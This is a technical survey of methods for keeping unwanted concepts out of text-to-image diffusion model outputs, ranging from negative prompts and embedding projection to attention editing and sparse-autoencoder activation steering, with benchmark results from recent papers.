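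In *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026) generated pairs of images, one from a positive prompt and one from its negated version. In a sample from FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image, people still saw the negated concept in 87.3% of the images for negated prompts. The benchmark's automatic score is the concept's measured presence under the positive prompt minus that under the negated one, so a perfect model would score 1. On the same prompts, GPT-Image-1.5 scored 0.093 and three open models averaged 0.027. These scores are somewhat too low, since people counted 6.2% as clear successes while the software counted 0.5%.

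FLUX.2 scored 0.058 when the prompt used an opposite, such as "dirty" for "clean", and 0.027 when it used "no" or "not". The other two open models also scored higher with opposites. Although all these scores are low, "a bare desk" would probably work better than "a desk without a lamp".

Prompts that negate a property also fail often. Across eleven models, Elfatairy and colleagues found that 85.0% of images were correct for prompts like "a red cup" but only 31.3% for prompts like "a non-red cup". Giving Stable Diffusion 1.5 a text encoder trained to represent negation raised its overall accuracy only from 14.5% to 14.9%. The comparison is rough because the two versions used different guidance scales, but it suggests that a better representation of "not red" helps little if the denoiser hasn't learned to use it.

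In *Why Instruction-Based Unlearning Fails in Diffusion Models?*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied why Stable Diffusion 1.5 doesn't follow instructions to forget a concept. Their prompts first told the model to forget something, such as Vincent van Gogh, and then asked for a picture of it. They measured how similar the prompt's CLIP embedding was to that of a plain description of the concept. Adding the instruction lowered the similarity by 0.045 on average over ten concepts. Deleting the words that named the concept lowered it by 0.241, while deleting the instruction words didn't lower it at all.

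They then measured how much of the denoiser's cross-attention went to the words naming the concept. Adding the instruction to the prompt lowered that share by only about 0.4 percentage points, averaged over all steps. The instruction words also received attention, but the model still drew the concept. Attention alone can't show what a word changes, but the images' CLIP similarity to the concept also fell by only 0.0006.

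Telling a model to forget Van Gogh and then paint him is contradictory, which partly explains why it fails. But SDXL also drifted towards Van Gogh when prompted only for a picture that didn't rely on his style. Naming an unrequested concept in order to exclude it may even make it more likely to appear. Guo and Du (2025) remark in *VSF* that "a scientist who is not wearing glasses" sometimes produces glasses more often than plain "a scientist". Comparing a "no crossing" prompt with the original on the same seeds can therefore help show whether the negation works.

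### Negative prompts

A negative prompt is a separate text that describes what to avoid. It takes the place of the empty prompt in guidance:

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_{\text{neg}}+s\,(\epsilon_{\text{pos}}-\epsilon_{\text{neg}}).$$

The model doesn't have to understand "no", because the guidance formula subtracts the prediction for the negative prompt. In the invented guidance example, the component for stripes on the road was 0.14 with the prompt, and guidance at a scale of 5 raised it to 0.30. If the negative prompt "pedestrian crossing" gives 0.50 for the same component, the guided value becomes 0.50 + 5 × (0.14 − 0.50) = −1.30, which pushes the image strongly away from stripes.

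The wording of the negative prompt also matters. If it were "zebra crossing", the word "zebra" might raise the negative prompt's prediction for a striped animal from 0.10 to 0.30, which would reduce the guided push towards the requested animal from 2.10 to 1.30.

Negative prompts also take effect late. *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts* (Ban, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied Stable Diffusion 2 with 30 denoising steps. The attention map for "glasses" covered a woman's face within the first four steps when the word was in the ordinary prompt, but not until the eighth when it was in the negative prompt. A negative prompt can cancel an object only where the object is forming, so it can't work until the ordinary prompt has produced something.

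A negative prompt can help create the object it names if it is applied too early. In one example, the model drew no glasses without a negative prompt, but drew them when "glasses" was the negative prompt for the first three steps only. Ban and colleagues explain that subtracting an object's shape from an empty background leaves a mark with that shape, much as adding it would, and the model's ordinary prediction then starts to fill the mark in. This continues after the negative prompt stops because the predictions at successive steps are nearly parallel. Measurements on five pairs of prompts support this explanation, but they don't show how often the effect occurs.

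Ban and colleagues therefore recommend using the negative prompt only from step 5 to step 15. They tested this on 6,000 prompts with five seeds each, trying to remove an object that the model had drawn. GPT-4V judged that the object was gone in 54.2% of cases when the negative prompt was limited to these steps, and in 63.5% when it was used at every step. (The caption of their results table reverses the two, but the ratios in the table show which is which.) The image made with the limited negative prompt was closer to the original in 82.8% of comparisons, so this method is better when preserving the rest of the picture matters more than reliably removing the object. Starting the negative prompt after step 11 was generally too late to remove the object.

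The fixed strength of the push is another weakness. Takagi and Sugiyama (2026), in *Asymptotically Exact Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models via Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, compare it with the exact correction for avoiding a concept $c$:

$$\nabla\log\bigl(1-p(c\mid x)\bigr)=-\frac{p(c\mid x)}{1-p(c\mid x)}\,\bigl(\nabla\log p(x\mid c)-\nabla\log p(x)\bigr).$$

The bracket is the direction from an ordinary image towards one with the concept. The fraction is the odds that the concept is present, which are about 0.01 when the probability is 1%, 1 at 50%, and 9 at 90%. An ordinary negative prompt uses a constant in place of the fraction, so it pushes just as hard when the concept is absent.

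One existing method, dynamic negative guidance, estimates the odds at every step, with an error of unknown size. Takagi and Sugiyama instead generate many images together and train a small classifier on them as they form. They then keep or discard images so that the results follow

$$p_{\text{target}}(x)\propto p(x)\,\bigl(1-p(c\mid x)\bigr)^{\lambda}.$$

The setting $\lambda$ now has a definite meaning, and the result becomes exact as the number of images grows. Producing a single picture without a crossing this way takes a lot of computation.

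Negative prompts have a more basic problem in fast models. FLUX.1 makes only one prediction per step, so there is no second prediction for a negative prompt to replace. When Guo and Du forced ordinary guidance onto Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo with four steps, the lake they had tried to exclude stayed in the picture and the colours became garish.

Their benchmark is deliberately hard, since each of its 200 prompts forbids an essential part of the object, such as a bicycle's wheels. A vision-language model judged whether the part was absent:

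| Method | Forbidden part absent |
|---|---|
| Nothing done (fast model) | 19.5% |
| Negative prompt, ordinary guidance with 28 steps | 30.0% |
| Negation in the prompt, Qwen-Image | 10.0% |
| Negative prompt, Qwen-Image | 19.0% |
| Draw the image, then tell an editing model to remove the part | 48.8% |

A crossing is not an essential part of a street, so it should be easier to remove. The method in the last row could also be a practical fallback for someone who needs only one picture. It took about 55 seconds per image, and the main object was right in 87.5% of the images.

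### Different prompts at different steps

Some unrequested concepts are a problem because they conflict with something the user requested. The prompt "A butterfly is in a bee's hive" tends to produce a butterfly on a flower, because the model associates butterflies with flowers, and flowers don't fit inside a hive. Huberman, Patashnik and colleagues (2025) call this conflict a contextual contradiction in *Image Generation from Contextually Contradictory Prompts*.

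Their attention maps show such associations. Flames were strongly linked to the word "dragon" in a prompt that didn't mention fire, and the moon was strongly linked to "howling". With the prompt "a woman writing with a dart", both "writing" and "dart" covered the area around the hand, but "writing" had more weight there, and the model drew a pen.

Better evidence comes from changing the prompt during generation. Given "a howling wolf and a flying bat at midday", the model began forming a night scene with a moon in the first steps. When the researchers started with a dog and a bird in the prompt and switched to the full prompt later, the scene stayed in daylight, and the dog and bird became a wolf and a bat. The substitute has to have the right shape and pose. When they used a rat instead of a bird, nothing was flying when the layout formed, and the final picture showed a sitting wolf with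 bat wings.

Stage-Aware Prompting automates this. GPT-4o reads the prompt, explains any conflict, and writes up to three prompts with the steps at which to use each. Its instructions include 20 worked examples. GPT-4o also scored the images for agreement with the original prompt, on a scale from 20 to 100:

| Test set | FLUX.1-dev | With changing prompts | Stable Diffusion 3 | With changing prompts |
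|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whoops! (500 prompts) | 78.9 | 85.1 | 82.6 | 85.9 |
| Whoops-Hard (100 of these) | 44.3 | 62.1 | 55.7 | 64.4 |
| ContraBench (40 prompts) | 57.2 | 66.2 | 57.5 | 65.3 |

The same model wrote the substitute prompts and graded the results, which is a weakness, but people agreed with its grades. In a study, 61 participants judged the new image closer to the prompt in 81% of comparisons with plain FLUX and 70% of those with plain Stable Diffusion 3. For comparison, negative prompts that a vision-language model chose during generation scored 56.3 on Whoops-Hard with Stable Diffusion 3, hardly better than the plain model. On simple prompts without a conflict, the substitute-prompt method left FLUX's score almost unchanged.

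Most failures came from a poor substitute (63%) or from things the image model couldn't draw anyway (33%). Timing rarely caused them. On Whoops-Hard, moving the switching points by up to one step didn't change the score, and moving them by up to two lowered it to 58.5.

For the zebra, the obvious plan is to start with "a horse and a street" and switch to the real prompt once the layout is fixed. A horse already has roughly the right shape, so the later steps mainly have to add stripes. This should help if the zebra crossing appears while the layout is forming. The earlier test of switching prompts in the other direction can check whether it does. The benchmark scores don't show whether the plan works, because they measure agreement with the prompt and don't count unrequested objects. FLUX-schnell uses only four steps, so it has few points at which to switch.

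### Subtracting a direction

If a concept corresponds to a direction in the embedding space, it seems natural to remove that direction. Let $e$ be an embedding and $v$ a vector of length 1 that points towards the concept. The edit subtracts some multiple of $v$, so $e'=e-\alpha v$, and the result should contain nothing along $v$:

$$e'\cdot v=e\cdot v-\alpha\,(v\cdot v)=0 .$$

Since $v\cdot v=1$, it follows that $\alpha=e\cdot v$, and therefore

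$$e'=e-(e\cdot v)\,v .$$

This is called projection. It removes everything along $v$, whichever word put it there.

The earlier overlap example shows how badly this can go. The crossing was $c=(1,0)$, the zebra $a=(0.6,0.8)$ and the street $b=(0.6,-0.8)$. The request for both is $a+b=(1.2,0)$, which lies wholly along $c$. Its dot product with $c$ is 1.2, so

$$e'=(1.2,0)-1.2\,(1,0)=(0,0).$$

Subtracting the crossing also removes the zebra and the street. A smaller subtraction wouldn't help, because the readings for the animal and the street shrink in proportion to the reading for the crossing.

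The problem is milder in more dimensions. Suppose the zebra and the street each have a direction of their own, with $a=(0.6,0.8,0)$, $b=(0.6,0,0.8)$ and $c=(1,0,0)$. Projection turns the sum $(1.2,0.8,0.8)$ into $(0,0.8,0.8)$. The readings for the zebra and the street fall from 1.36 to 0.64, below the drawing threshold of 1. Multiplying the remaining vector by 1.6 brings both back above the threshold and leaves the reading for the crossing at zero. An engineer can check for the problem beforehand by computing how much of each requested object's vector remains after projection.

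Real embeddings may not have such a convenient direction. Friedrich and colleagues removed a single "unsafe" direction, but this had no visible effect. Guo and Du reversed the sign of the unwanted concept's whole embedding and added it to the prompt, with almost no effect. They suspect this reverses the keys as well as the values, so the edit acts on the image positions that least resemble the concept.

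### Checking for the concept before subtracting

Subtracting a concept from every prompt damages prompts that never contained it. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Surgery*, therefore estimate first whether the concept is there. Their method works on the complete sequence of token vectors from the CLIP encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4:

1. Encode the concept's name and an empty prompt. Their difference, $\Delta$, is the concept's direction.
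2. Compute $\alpha$, the cosine similarity between the user's embedding $e$ and $\Delta$.
3. Turn it into a presence score between 0 and 1:

$$\hat\rho=\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-(\alpha-\beta)/\gamma\right)} .$$

4. If the score is at least 0.5, replace the embedding with $e'=e-\hat\rho\,\Delta$. Otherwise leave it alone.

The researchers set $\beta$ for each task and used $\gamma=0.02$, which makes the change from absent to present quite abrupt. If $\beta$ were 0.20, a similarity of 0.25 would give a score of 0.92 and a nearly full subtraction, while 0.15 would give a score of 0.08 and no edit.

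Removing several concepts one after another would repeatedly subtract whatever they have in common. With gulls and sparrows, it would subtract most of the general concept of a bird twice. Semantic Surgery instead combines the names of all detected concepts into one text, "gull, sparrow", encodes it, and subtracts the resulting direction once, at the strength of the highest presence score.

A concept can also reappear even when the edited embedding no longer contains it. For example, Xiong and colleagues note that "road" may lead the denoiser to add trees. As an optional remedy, they run a detector on the finished image. If it finds a forbidden concept, the software adds that concept to the list, redoes the subtraction from the original embedding and regenerates the image.

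The second pass matters most for the crossing. If a prompt names only a zebra and a street, "pedestrian crossing" may get a low presence score, and the first pass then changes nothing. The detector can still find the crossing in the picture, but the subtraction that follows has the same overlap problem and may weaken the zebra or the street.

For ten kinds of object, a detector still found the erased object in 1.5% of images with simple prompts and 2.0% with paraphrased ones. With MACE, which changes the model's weights and was the best competing method on simple prompts, the detector found it in 0.4% and 13.8%. Other objects appeared correctly in 85.6% of images, compared with 87.3% before the edit. After 100 celebrities were removed, a face recogniser identified them in about 0.5% of images and identified 100 other celebrities in about 94%.

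The nudity test comes closer to testing suppression of an unrequested concept, because its 4,703 prompts contain no explicit words. The number of exposed body parts that a detector found fell from 751 to 1, and the researchers credit the visual check for much of this. The next-best method they compared left 55. A visual check can inflate the results if the same detector also does the final scoring, so Xiong and colleagues scored the object test with a separate detector.

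All these experiments removed a concept that nobody wanted in any form, so they don't show whether the method can remove a crossing while keeping the zebra's stripes.

### Switching off features in the encoder

A sparse autoencoder offers finer control than a single direction for each concept. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (Tian, Nan and colleagues, 2025) presents Interpret-then-Deactivate, which places a sparse autoencoder inside the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4. For each token, the method scales down the features that belong to the unwanted concept, without retraining the image model.

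The main difficulty is that concepts share features. "Nudity" and "person" both involve the human body, so switching off everything active on "nudity" would damage ordinary pictures of people. Tian and colleagues first list the strongest features for the target, then do the same for a set of harmless concepts $R$, and keep only what is left:

$$F_{\text{off}}=F_{\text{target}}\setminus\bigcup_{r\in R}F_r .$$

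To erase several concepts, they combine the lists of leftover features, with no further training.

The autoencoder's reconstruction errors could still degrade the results of harmless prompts. A second safeguard therefore uses the size of the error to detect whether a token's vector contains a target concept, and leaves the vector unchanged if it doesn't. In a test with 50 target celebrities, the errors for their names were clearly separate from those for other celebrities, artists and ordinary captions.

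After the edit, a recogniser identified none of the 50 celebrities. It identified 100 others in 89.1% of images, the same share as with the unmodified model. On 10,000 captions by real users, which the autoencoder hadn't seen in training, the images changed very little. Their FID, here a measure of distance from the original model's images, was 0.91, compared with 4.18 for the next best method. On the nudity prompts, the number of exposed body parts fell from 743 to 18. (The paper prints the first total as 73, but the counts for the individual body parts add up to 743.)

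To keep the zebra intact, an engineer would put "zebra" and "street" on the harmless list. The stripe features would then stay on, and the edit would affect only features specific to crossings. But if every feature of the crossing also belongs to the zebra or the street, no features are left to switch off. Choosing features more carefully doesn't help in that case, because the crossing comes from how the features combine. The safeguard may also fail to trigger, since it was tested on concepts that the prompt named or strongly suggested.

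Another approach is to decide in advance which part of the representation belongs to which concept. El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, gave each concept in a small dictionary a block of ten numbers and trained a decoder to rebuild Stable Diffusion 3.5's prompt embeddings from these blocks. Training on 1,500 prompts took 12 minutes. Setting a block to zero removes its concept. Swapping one block for another changed hair colour correctly in every one of more than 50 images, though it sometimes changed other parts of the picture too. The method can't remove a concept that appears in the image but not in the prompt, because that concept's block is already zero.

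## Changing attention and activations while the image forms

If a crossing arises only inside the denoiser, an engineer can't subtract it from the prompt's vectors and has to change what the denoiser computes. The engineer can change attention, which determines how much each image position reads from each token, or activations, which are the vectors that the layers pass on. Neither edit changes the model's weights, so both are easy to switch off for prompts that don't need them.

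### Keeping one object's words away from another

With the prompt "A cow and a horse in a farm", FLUX.1-dev gave the horse some of the cow's features, visible in its ears and mouth. Ventura, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *DeLeaker*, reduce this kind of leakage by changing the attention scores before softmax:

1. Find the image positions of each object. DeLeaker averages the scores between every image position and the object's words, and keeps the positions that score more than 0.9 standard deviations above the mean.
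2. Stop each object's positions from reading the other object's words. Also cut the strongest links between the two objects' image positions.
3. Strengthen the link between each object's positions and its own words.

For a position $q$ in the region of object $i$, with $j$ as the other object, the new score for token $k$ is

$$a'_{qk}=\begin{cases}-\infty & k \text{ is a word for } j\\ -\infty & k \text{ is in the region of } j \text{ and } a_{qk}>\mu_{ij}+2\sigma_{ij}\\ 1.2\,a_{qk} & k \text{ is a word for } i\\ a_{qk} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

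Here $\mu_{ij}$ and $\sigma_{ij}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores between the two regions. Softmax turns a score of $-\infty$ into a weight of zero. In the earlier invented example, a position gave "zebra", "street" and a third token weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If that position belongs to the zebra, the new weights are about 0.92, 0 and 0.08. (The paper's printed equation swaps the two objects' words, so anyone implementing the method should follow its prose instead.)

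DeLeaker's edits begin after the first of 20 steps and stop after the thirteenth, and they apply in all 57 blocks. The objects' regions are already clear in the first step, but when objects leak into each other, their regions start to blend by about the twelfth. DeLeaker needs no training, hand-drawn layout or extra runs of the denoiser.

To test it, Ventura and colleagues built SLIM, a set of 1,130 FLUX.1-dev images with visible leakage. GPT-4o wrote most of the prompts by pairing animals that look alike, and two of the researchers checked the images by hand. Gemini 1.5 then compared each repaired image with the original. The results for the 840 images of animal pairs were:

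| Method | Better | Unchanged | Worse | Visible change (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate region for each animal (RAG-Diffusion) | 21.7% | 5.0% | 73.3% | 0.72 |
| Prompt that asks for no leakage | 35.5% | 35.4% | 29.2% | 0.33 |
| Prompt that describes each animal | 46.7% | 25.7% | 27.6% | 0.41 |
| DeLeaker | 55.8% | 25.4% | 18.8% | 0.22 |
| DeLeaker with the descriptions | 62.1% | 16.0% | 21.9% | 0.43 |

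Every starting image had leakage, so almost any change would improve some of them. The prompt that only asks for no leakage improved 35% of the images and worsened 29%, which gives an idea of how many. DeLeaker improved three times as many images as it worsened, which is much harder to attribute to chance. People who judged a sample of 60 prompts preferred DeLeaker's image in 67.8% of cases. Gemini's ratings correlated only moderately with people's judgments (0.43).

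Most of the benefit came from strengthening each object's link to its own words. That edit alone produced 90% as many major improvements as the full method, and removing it cut them to 54%. Cutting links between image positions made no clear difference. It sometimes caused artefacts on the SANA model, so Ventura and colleagues did not use it on that model.

They conclude that leakage comes mainly from faulty alignment between text and image. But the experiment shows only where an edit works, and the error may start elsewhere. Kaplan and colleagues traced most of their selected failures to the text encoder, but those failures involved words with two meanings rather than animals that look alike.

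DeLeaker can't locate the region of an unrequested zebra crossing because no word in the prompt refers to it. It could still block attention from the road region to the word "zebra". That should help if the stripes reach the road through that attention, but not if the vector for "street" already encodes them.

### Moving objects apart before the first step

An even earlier edit changes only the starting noise. In *Rectify Then Diffuse*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that SDXL's attention maps for two objects often overlap heavily before denoising begins, and that images with this overlap tend to lose one object or blend the two.

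Their method runs the denoiser once on the starting noise $x_T$ and makes an attention map for each object. It rescales each map to run from 0 to 1 and measures the overlap of every pair:

$$O_{ij}=\frac{\langle M_i,M_j\rangle}{\lVert M_i\rVert_1+\lVert M_j\rVert_1-\langle M_i,M_j\rangle}.$$

The numerator multiplies the two maps position by position and adds up the results, so it is large when both objects claim the same places. In the denominator, $\lVert M_i\rVert_1$ is the sum of all values in map $i$. The method then calculates the direction $g$ in which a small change to the noise would reduce the average overlap fastest, and takes one step that way:

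$$x_T'=x_T+0.02\,\lVert x_T\rVert\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert}.$$

The correction's length is always 2% of the noise vector's length. After the correction, generation proceeds with the ordinary sampler. On an H200 graphics card, the correction added 0.31 seconds to a generation time of 4.89 seconds.

Zhu and colleagues scored the images with BLIP-VQA, which uses a vision-language model to check whether the requested content appears, and ImageReward, which predicts how much people would like an image given its prompt.

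| Prompt | BLIP-VQA, plain SDXL | Corrected | ImageReward, plain SDXL | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two animals | 0.695 | 0.808 | 0.78 | 1.29 |
| Animal and object | 0.865 | 0.842 | 1.56 | 1.59 |
| Two objects | 0.493 | 0.750 | 0.68 | 1.21 |

The gains are large where SDXL was weak, but there was little room for improvement where it already did well, and its presence score there fell slightly. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the overall BLIP-VQA score rose only from 0.706 to 0.711, so the benefit may depend on the model.

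Using four updates instead of one didn't help. The presence score for two objects fell only to 0.732, but ImageReward dropped from 1.21 to 0.83, so the objects were mostly still there but people would probably like the images less.

This method is better suited to the bus station image, where the zebra went missing, than to an image with an extra crossing. None of the scores counts unrequested objects. Pushing the two maps apart may also be wrong when the zebra is supposed to stand in the street. Zhu and colleagues say their method doesn't yet model relations such as holding and wearing.

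### The steering formula

Steering an activation means adding a direction to it. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *D-Scope*, write the edit for image position $p$ at step $t$ as

$$h'_{t,p}=h_{t,p}+M_p\,\rho\,R(t)\,u .$$

- $h_{t,p}$ is the activation after the chosen block.
- $M_p$ is 1 inside the region to be edited and 0 elsewhere.
- $u$ is the feature's direction, scaled to length 1.
- $R(t)$ is the typical length of an activation at that block and step.
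- $\rho$ is the strength. A negative value pushes away from the feature.

Including $R(t)$ makes strengths comparable between blocks and steps. A $\rho$ of 0.15 always adds a vector 15% as long as a typical activation, whereas a raw multiplier of 400 might have little effect in one layer and ruin the image in another.

The formula adds the same amount throughout the region, whether or not the feature is active there. The alternative, which Mazur and colleagues used, is to multiply the feature's own strength $z_i$ by a factor $m$:

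$$h'=h+(m-1)\,z_i\,d_i .$$

Positions where the feature is inactive stay unchanged, which makes this version the safer first choice for removing something.

In one example, Xu and colleagues steered an image towards "red dress". Raising $\rho$ from 0.15 to 0.30 made the dress no redder by their measure but nearly doubled the visible change outside it. The mask limits where the edit is applied, but later layers exchange information between positions and spread its effects beyond the masked area.

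The researchers' main contribution is a way to find a direction from a written description. They collect the image patches on which each feature is most active, and choose the feature whose patches best match the text. They first subtract "dress" from "red dress" so that they don't select a feature for dresses. A single feature chosen from text achieved up to 86% of the effect of a direction computed from matched pairs of images. But they picked the best strength for each case afterwards, so the effect would probably be smaller with a strength fixed in advance. To find a feature for a pedestrian crossing, one would subtract "a street" from "a street with a pedestrian crossing".

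### Steering the text encoder

Kim and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *Concept Steerers*, apply the same idea before the denoiser starts. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, they trained a sparse autoencoder on the tenth of the CLIP encoder's 12 layers. To steer, they pass the concept's description $x_C$ through the autoencoder and add the result to the prompt's representation $x$:

$$x_{\text{steered}}=x+W_{\text{dec}}\bigl(\lambda\,\mathrm{Enc}(x_C)\bigr).$$

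A negative $\lambda$ suppresses the concept, and the FLUX.1 examples use values between −0.1 and −0.35. The edit happens once per prompt, so it adds very little time.

Kim and Ghadiyaram's method reduced the share of images with nudity from 17.8% to 0.36% on I2P, the prompt collection from Xiong and colleagues' nudity test. They had trained the autoencoder on these same prompts, which probably helped. An ordinary negative prompt reduced the share to 0.74%. The method's advantage was much clearer on four sets of adversarial prompts, where it reduced the average from 87.1% to 4.3%, while a negative prompt reduced it to 27.0%. On ordinary captions, FID worsened from 16.7 to 18.7.

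The added vector depends only on the concept, so it is the same for every prompt, including prompts that never mention the concept. This helps remove an unrequested zebra crossing, because the method doesn't have to detect a crossing in the text first. But if the crossing's vector also encodes stripes, the method removes stripes from the zebra too.

### Replacing activations

*ActErase* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) copies activations from a harmless run into the MLP layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5 instead of adding a direction.

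They first run the model on pairs of prompts, one with the unwanted concept and one without, and compute an importance score for each part of the activation. With $I_t$ for the score under the unwanted prompt and $I_s$ for the score under the harmless one, the edit applies only where

$$I_s\ge\tau\quad\text{and}\quad I_s<I_t .$$

The threshold $\tau$ leaves out parts that matter little. The remaining parts form a mask $M$, and during generation the model uses

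$$x'=M\odot x_{\text{avg}}+(1-M)\odot x ,$$

where $x_{\text{avg}}$ is the average activation from the harmless runs. This happens in all the MLP layers at every step. To remove several concepts, the researchers combine their masks and average the replacements where the masks overlap.

On the I2P prompts, a detector found 6 exposed body parts instead of 665. Across I2P and several adversarial prompt sets, nudity still appeared in an average of 0.6% of cases. On 30,000 ordinary captions, FID improved slightly, from 17.00 to 16.65, while the CLIP score for agreement with the caption fell from 31.4 to 30.4.

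The prompt pair determines what is removed. Comparing "a zebra and a street" with "a horse and a street" would mark the zebra as well as the crossing. Comparing "a street with a pedestrian crossing" with "a street" is better, although the mask may then miss features specific to crossings that the word "zebra" helped produce.

### Why the middle of the network transferred best

*Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared three places to steer FLUX.1-dev: the text encoder, the double-stream blocks in the middle, and the single-stream blocks near the output. The goal was to find where features learned from some kinds of harm would also work on another kind.

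At each place, they trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences between activations for safe and harmful prompts. The training prompts covered six categories, including violence and self-harm. To adapt it to sexual content, they kept the encoder half and retrained only the decoder half on a few examples. During generation, they steered in one of two ways:

$$\text{Blend:}\quad a'=(1-\beta)\,a+\beta\,\hat a,\qquad\quad \text{Repel:}\quad a'=a-\gamma\,(\hat a_{\text{harm}}-a).$$

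Blend moves the activation $a$ towards the autoencoder's safe version, $\hat a$, while Repel moves it away from the part built from harmful features, $\hat a_{\text{harm}}$. Repel equals $(1+\gamma)\,a-\gamma\,\hat a_{\text{harm}}$, so it also enlarges the whole activation. The researchers limit the size of the change to keep the image from collapsing.

They generated ten images per prompt. After adaptation to sexual content, the results were:

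| Where they steered | Unsafe images, sexual prompts | Unsafe images, all prompts | Prompts with at least one unsafe image | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 16.5% | 24.7% | 54.0% | Not applicable |
| Text encoder | 12.9% | 20.5% | 56.0% | 1.4 |
| Double-stream blocks | 11.8% | 18.9% | 54.3% | 6.4 |
| Single-stream blocks | 14.7% | 24.4% | 60.1% | 11.9 |

Steering in the middle produced the fewest unsafe images. Steering late barely changed their overall number, spread them over more prompts than before, and disturbed the pictures most. When Xue and colleagues adapted the features to violence instead, late steering did even worse.

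The middle blocks have an advantage only in transfer. Before adaptation, the late blocks did better, with 21.8% unsafe images against 24.3% for the middle blocks. Adapting to sexual content then improved results for the middle blocks and worsened them for the late blocks.

Xue and colleagues attribute this to what the activations contain at each depth. In the text encoder, activations group by meaning but represent only the prompt. In the middle layers, meaning has begun to attach to parts of the image, and kinds of harm still form recognisable groups. In layers near the output, content is mixed with texture and layout, so a direction that removes one kind of harm may affect another differently. Two-dimensional plots of the activations fit this account, but the researchers didn't test attention layers, MLPs or individual steps separately. An intervention strength that suits one depth also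 may not suit another.

Depth also accounts for only part of their best result. The full method, SafeDIG, scores combinations of place and operation in advance and trains the most promising one. It reduced unsafe images to 11.5% and affected prompts to 38.0%.

### Detecting a concept without editing it

Sparse features can reliably detect and locate objects in a diffusion model's activations, but changing the features' strengths to remove a concept often spoils the image. The edit produces activations outside the model's normal range, which the later layers turn into severe artefacts.

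For example, if an activation has length 40 and a crossing feature contributes 4 of it, setting the feature to zero changes the activation by a tenth of its length. Multiplying the feature by −20 changes it by 84, more than twice its length. Even setting a feature to zero can cause problems if the features that normally accompany it stay on, since the later layers may never have received that combination.

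The alternative is to use the features only as a detector:

1. Encode the activation at each image position.
2. Mark the positions where the unwanted object's features are active.
3. Replace the whole activation at those positions with one that doesn't contain the object.
4. Let the denoiser continue.

The replacement is the kind of activation the model already produces, so the overall statistics stay normal and objects disappear more cleanly than with direct steering. ActErase has a similar advantage, but it mixes parts of two activations, so the result is less certain to be normal.

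A crossing is a promising case for this method because it usually has bare road beside it to copy from. The method needs a feature that marks only the painted bars, not every stripe, or it will replace the zebra too. If the zebra stands on the crossing, replacing whole positions may also remove its hooves.

### Choosing features for removal and insertion

Direct steering still depends on choosing the right features. In *ESSI*, Baker (2026) compared five ways of choosing them on SDXL-Turbo, using the same features to remove an object and to add it to other images. Adding the object is a useful check because an edit can make an object disappear by damaging the picture.

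ESSI, Baker's own method, generates images of each object and outlines the object with a segmentation program. It ranks features by how much larger their share of the total activity is inside those outlines than inside the outlines of other objects. It then keeps the smallest set that lets a simple classifier tell the object from the background at least 95% as accurately as all the features together, up to a limit of 64 features.

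The removal strength can be set by searching over generated images or by an automatic rule that doesn't generate any. The rule picks the weakest edit that makes a second classifier, applied to the edited block's activations, miss at least 95% of the object positions it detected before the edit.

The test covered 20 objects in 50 styles:

| How the features were chosen | Object gone, automatic strength | Object gone, searched strength | Other objects kept, searched strength | Best insertion score |
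|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 72.2% | 93.7% | 98.3% | 2.59 |
| ESSI | 67.6% | 82.7% | 99.5% | 2.64 |
| Adaptive thresholding | 66.8% | 69.4% | 99.6% | 2.52 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 67.8% | 61.5% | 99.3% | 1.88 |
| CASL, middle block | 45.5% | 25.4% | 73.8% | 0.64 |

The insertion score divides the change in a classifier's output for the added object by the average change for the other objects, so a score of 1 would mean no selective effect. SAeUron, an earlier method that ranks features over the whole image, was best at removing objects. The best method for inserting them depended on how the strength was set. CASL's poor results may not be typical, since it was designed and tested on faces with a different model.

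ESSI's main claimed advantage is that it needs less computation than SAeUron. The version that removed 82.7% of objects uses about one-eighth as many operations, including the search for the best strength. Choosing features alone takes ESSI about 28 trillion operations per object, roughly 9,000 times fewer than SAeUron, but SAeUron's figure includes its strength search. The same kind of search adds 30.6 quadrillion operations for ESSI.

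The automatic strengths are set to make the object nearly undetectable in the edited block, yet about a third of the finished images still contained it. A check inside the network therefore isn't enough to confirm that the object will be absent from the image. Baker points out that later blocks and the text can restore the concept, much as the red kept returning to Mazur and colleagues' stop signs.

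### Why some edits work and others spoil the image

The successful experiments are compatible with the finding that editing sparse features causes artefacts, because they made different changes and used different criteria for success.

| Source | Model | Place of the edit | Counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventura and colleagues | FLUX.1-dev | Attention in all blocks, steps 2 to 13 of 20 | Both animals look more typical |
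| Kim and Ghadiyaram | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | One layer of the text encoder | No nudity detected |
| Sun and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | All MLP layers, every step | Fewer exposed body parts detected |
| Xue and colleagues | FLUX.1-dev | One depth at a time | Fewer images flagged as unsafe |
| Baker | SDXL-Turbo | One U-Net block | Classifier no longer finds the object |

An image with a smear where a body was can still pass a nudity detector, because it shows no exposed skin. Kim and Ghadiyaram, and Sun and colleagues, measured image quality on ordinary captions, where there was usually nothing to remove. In Baker's test, only 50 of the 1,000 images in each FID calculation contained the object being removed, so damage to those images would barely affect the score. Erasing an object cleanly is more demanding, because the model has to fill the gap with believable background.

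The model may matter as well. SAeUron removed 93.7% of objects from SDXL-Turbo's images. When Xue and colleagues adapted it to FLUX.1-dev and tested it on unsafe content, the share of unsafe images fell only from 24.7% to 21.0%, and the share of prompts that produced at least one unsafe image rose from 54.0% to 57.3%. The two tests used different tasks as well as different models, so it's unclear which caused the difference in results.

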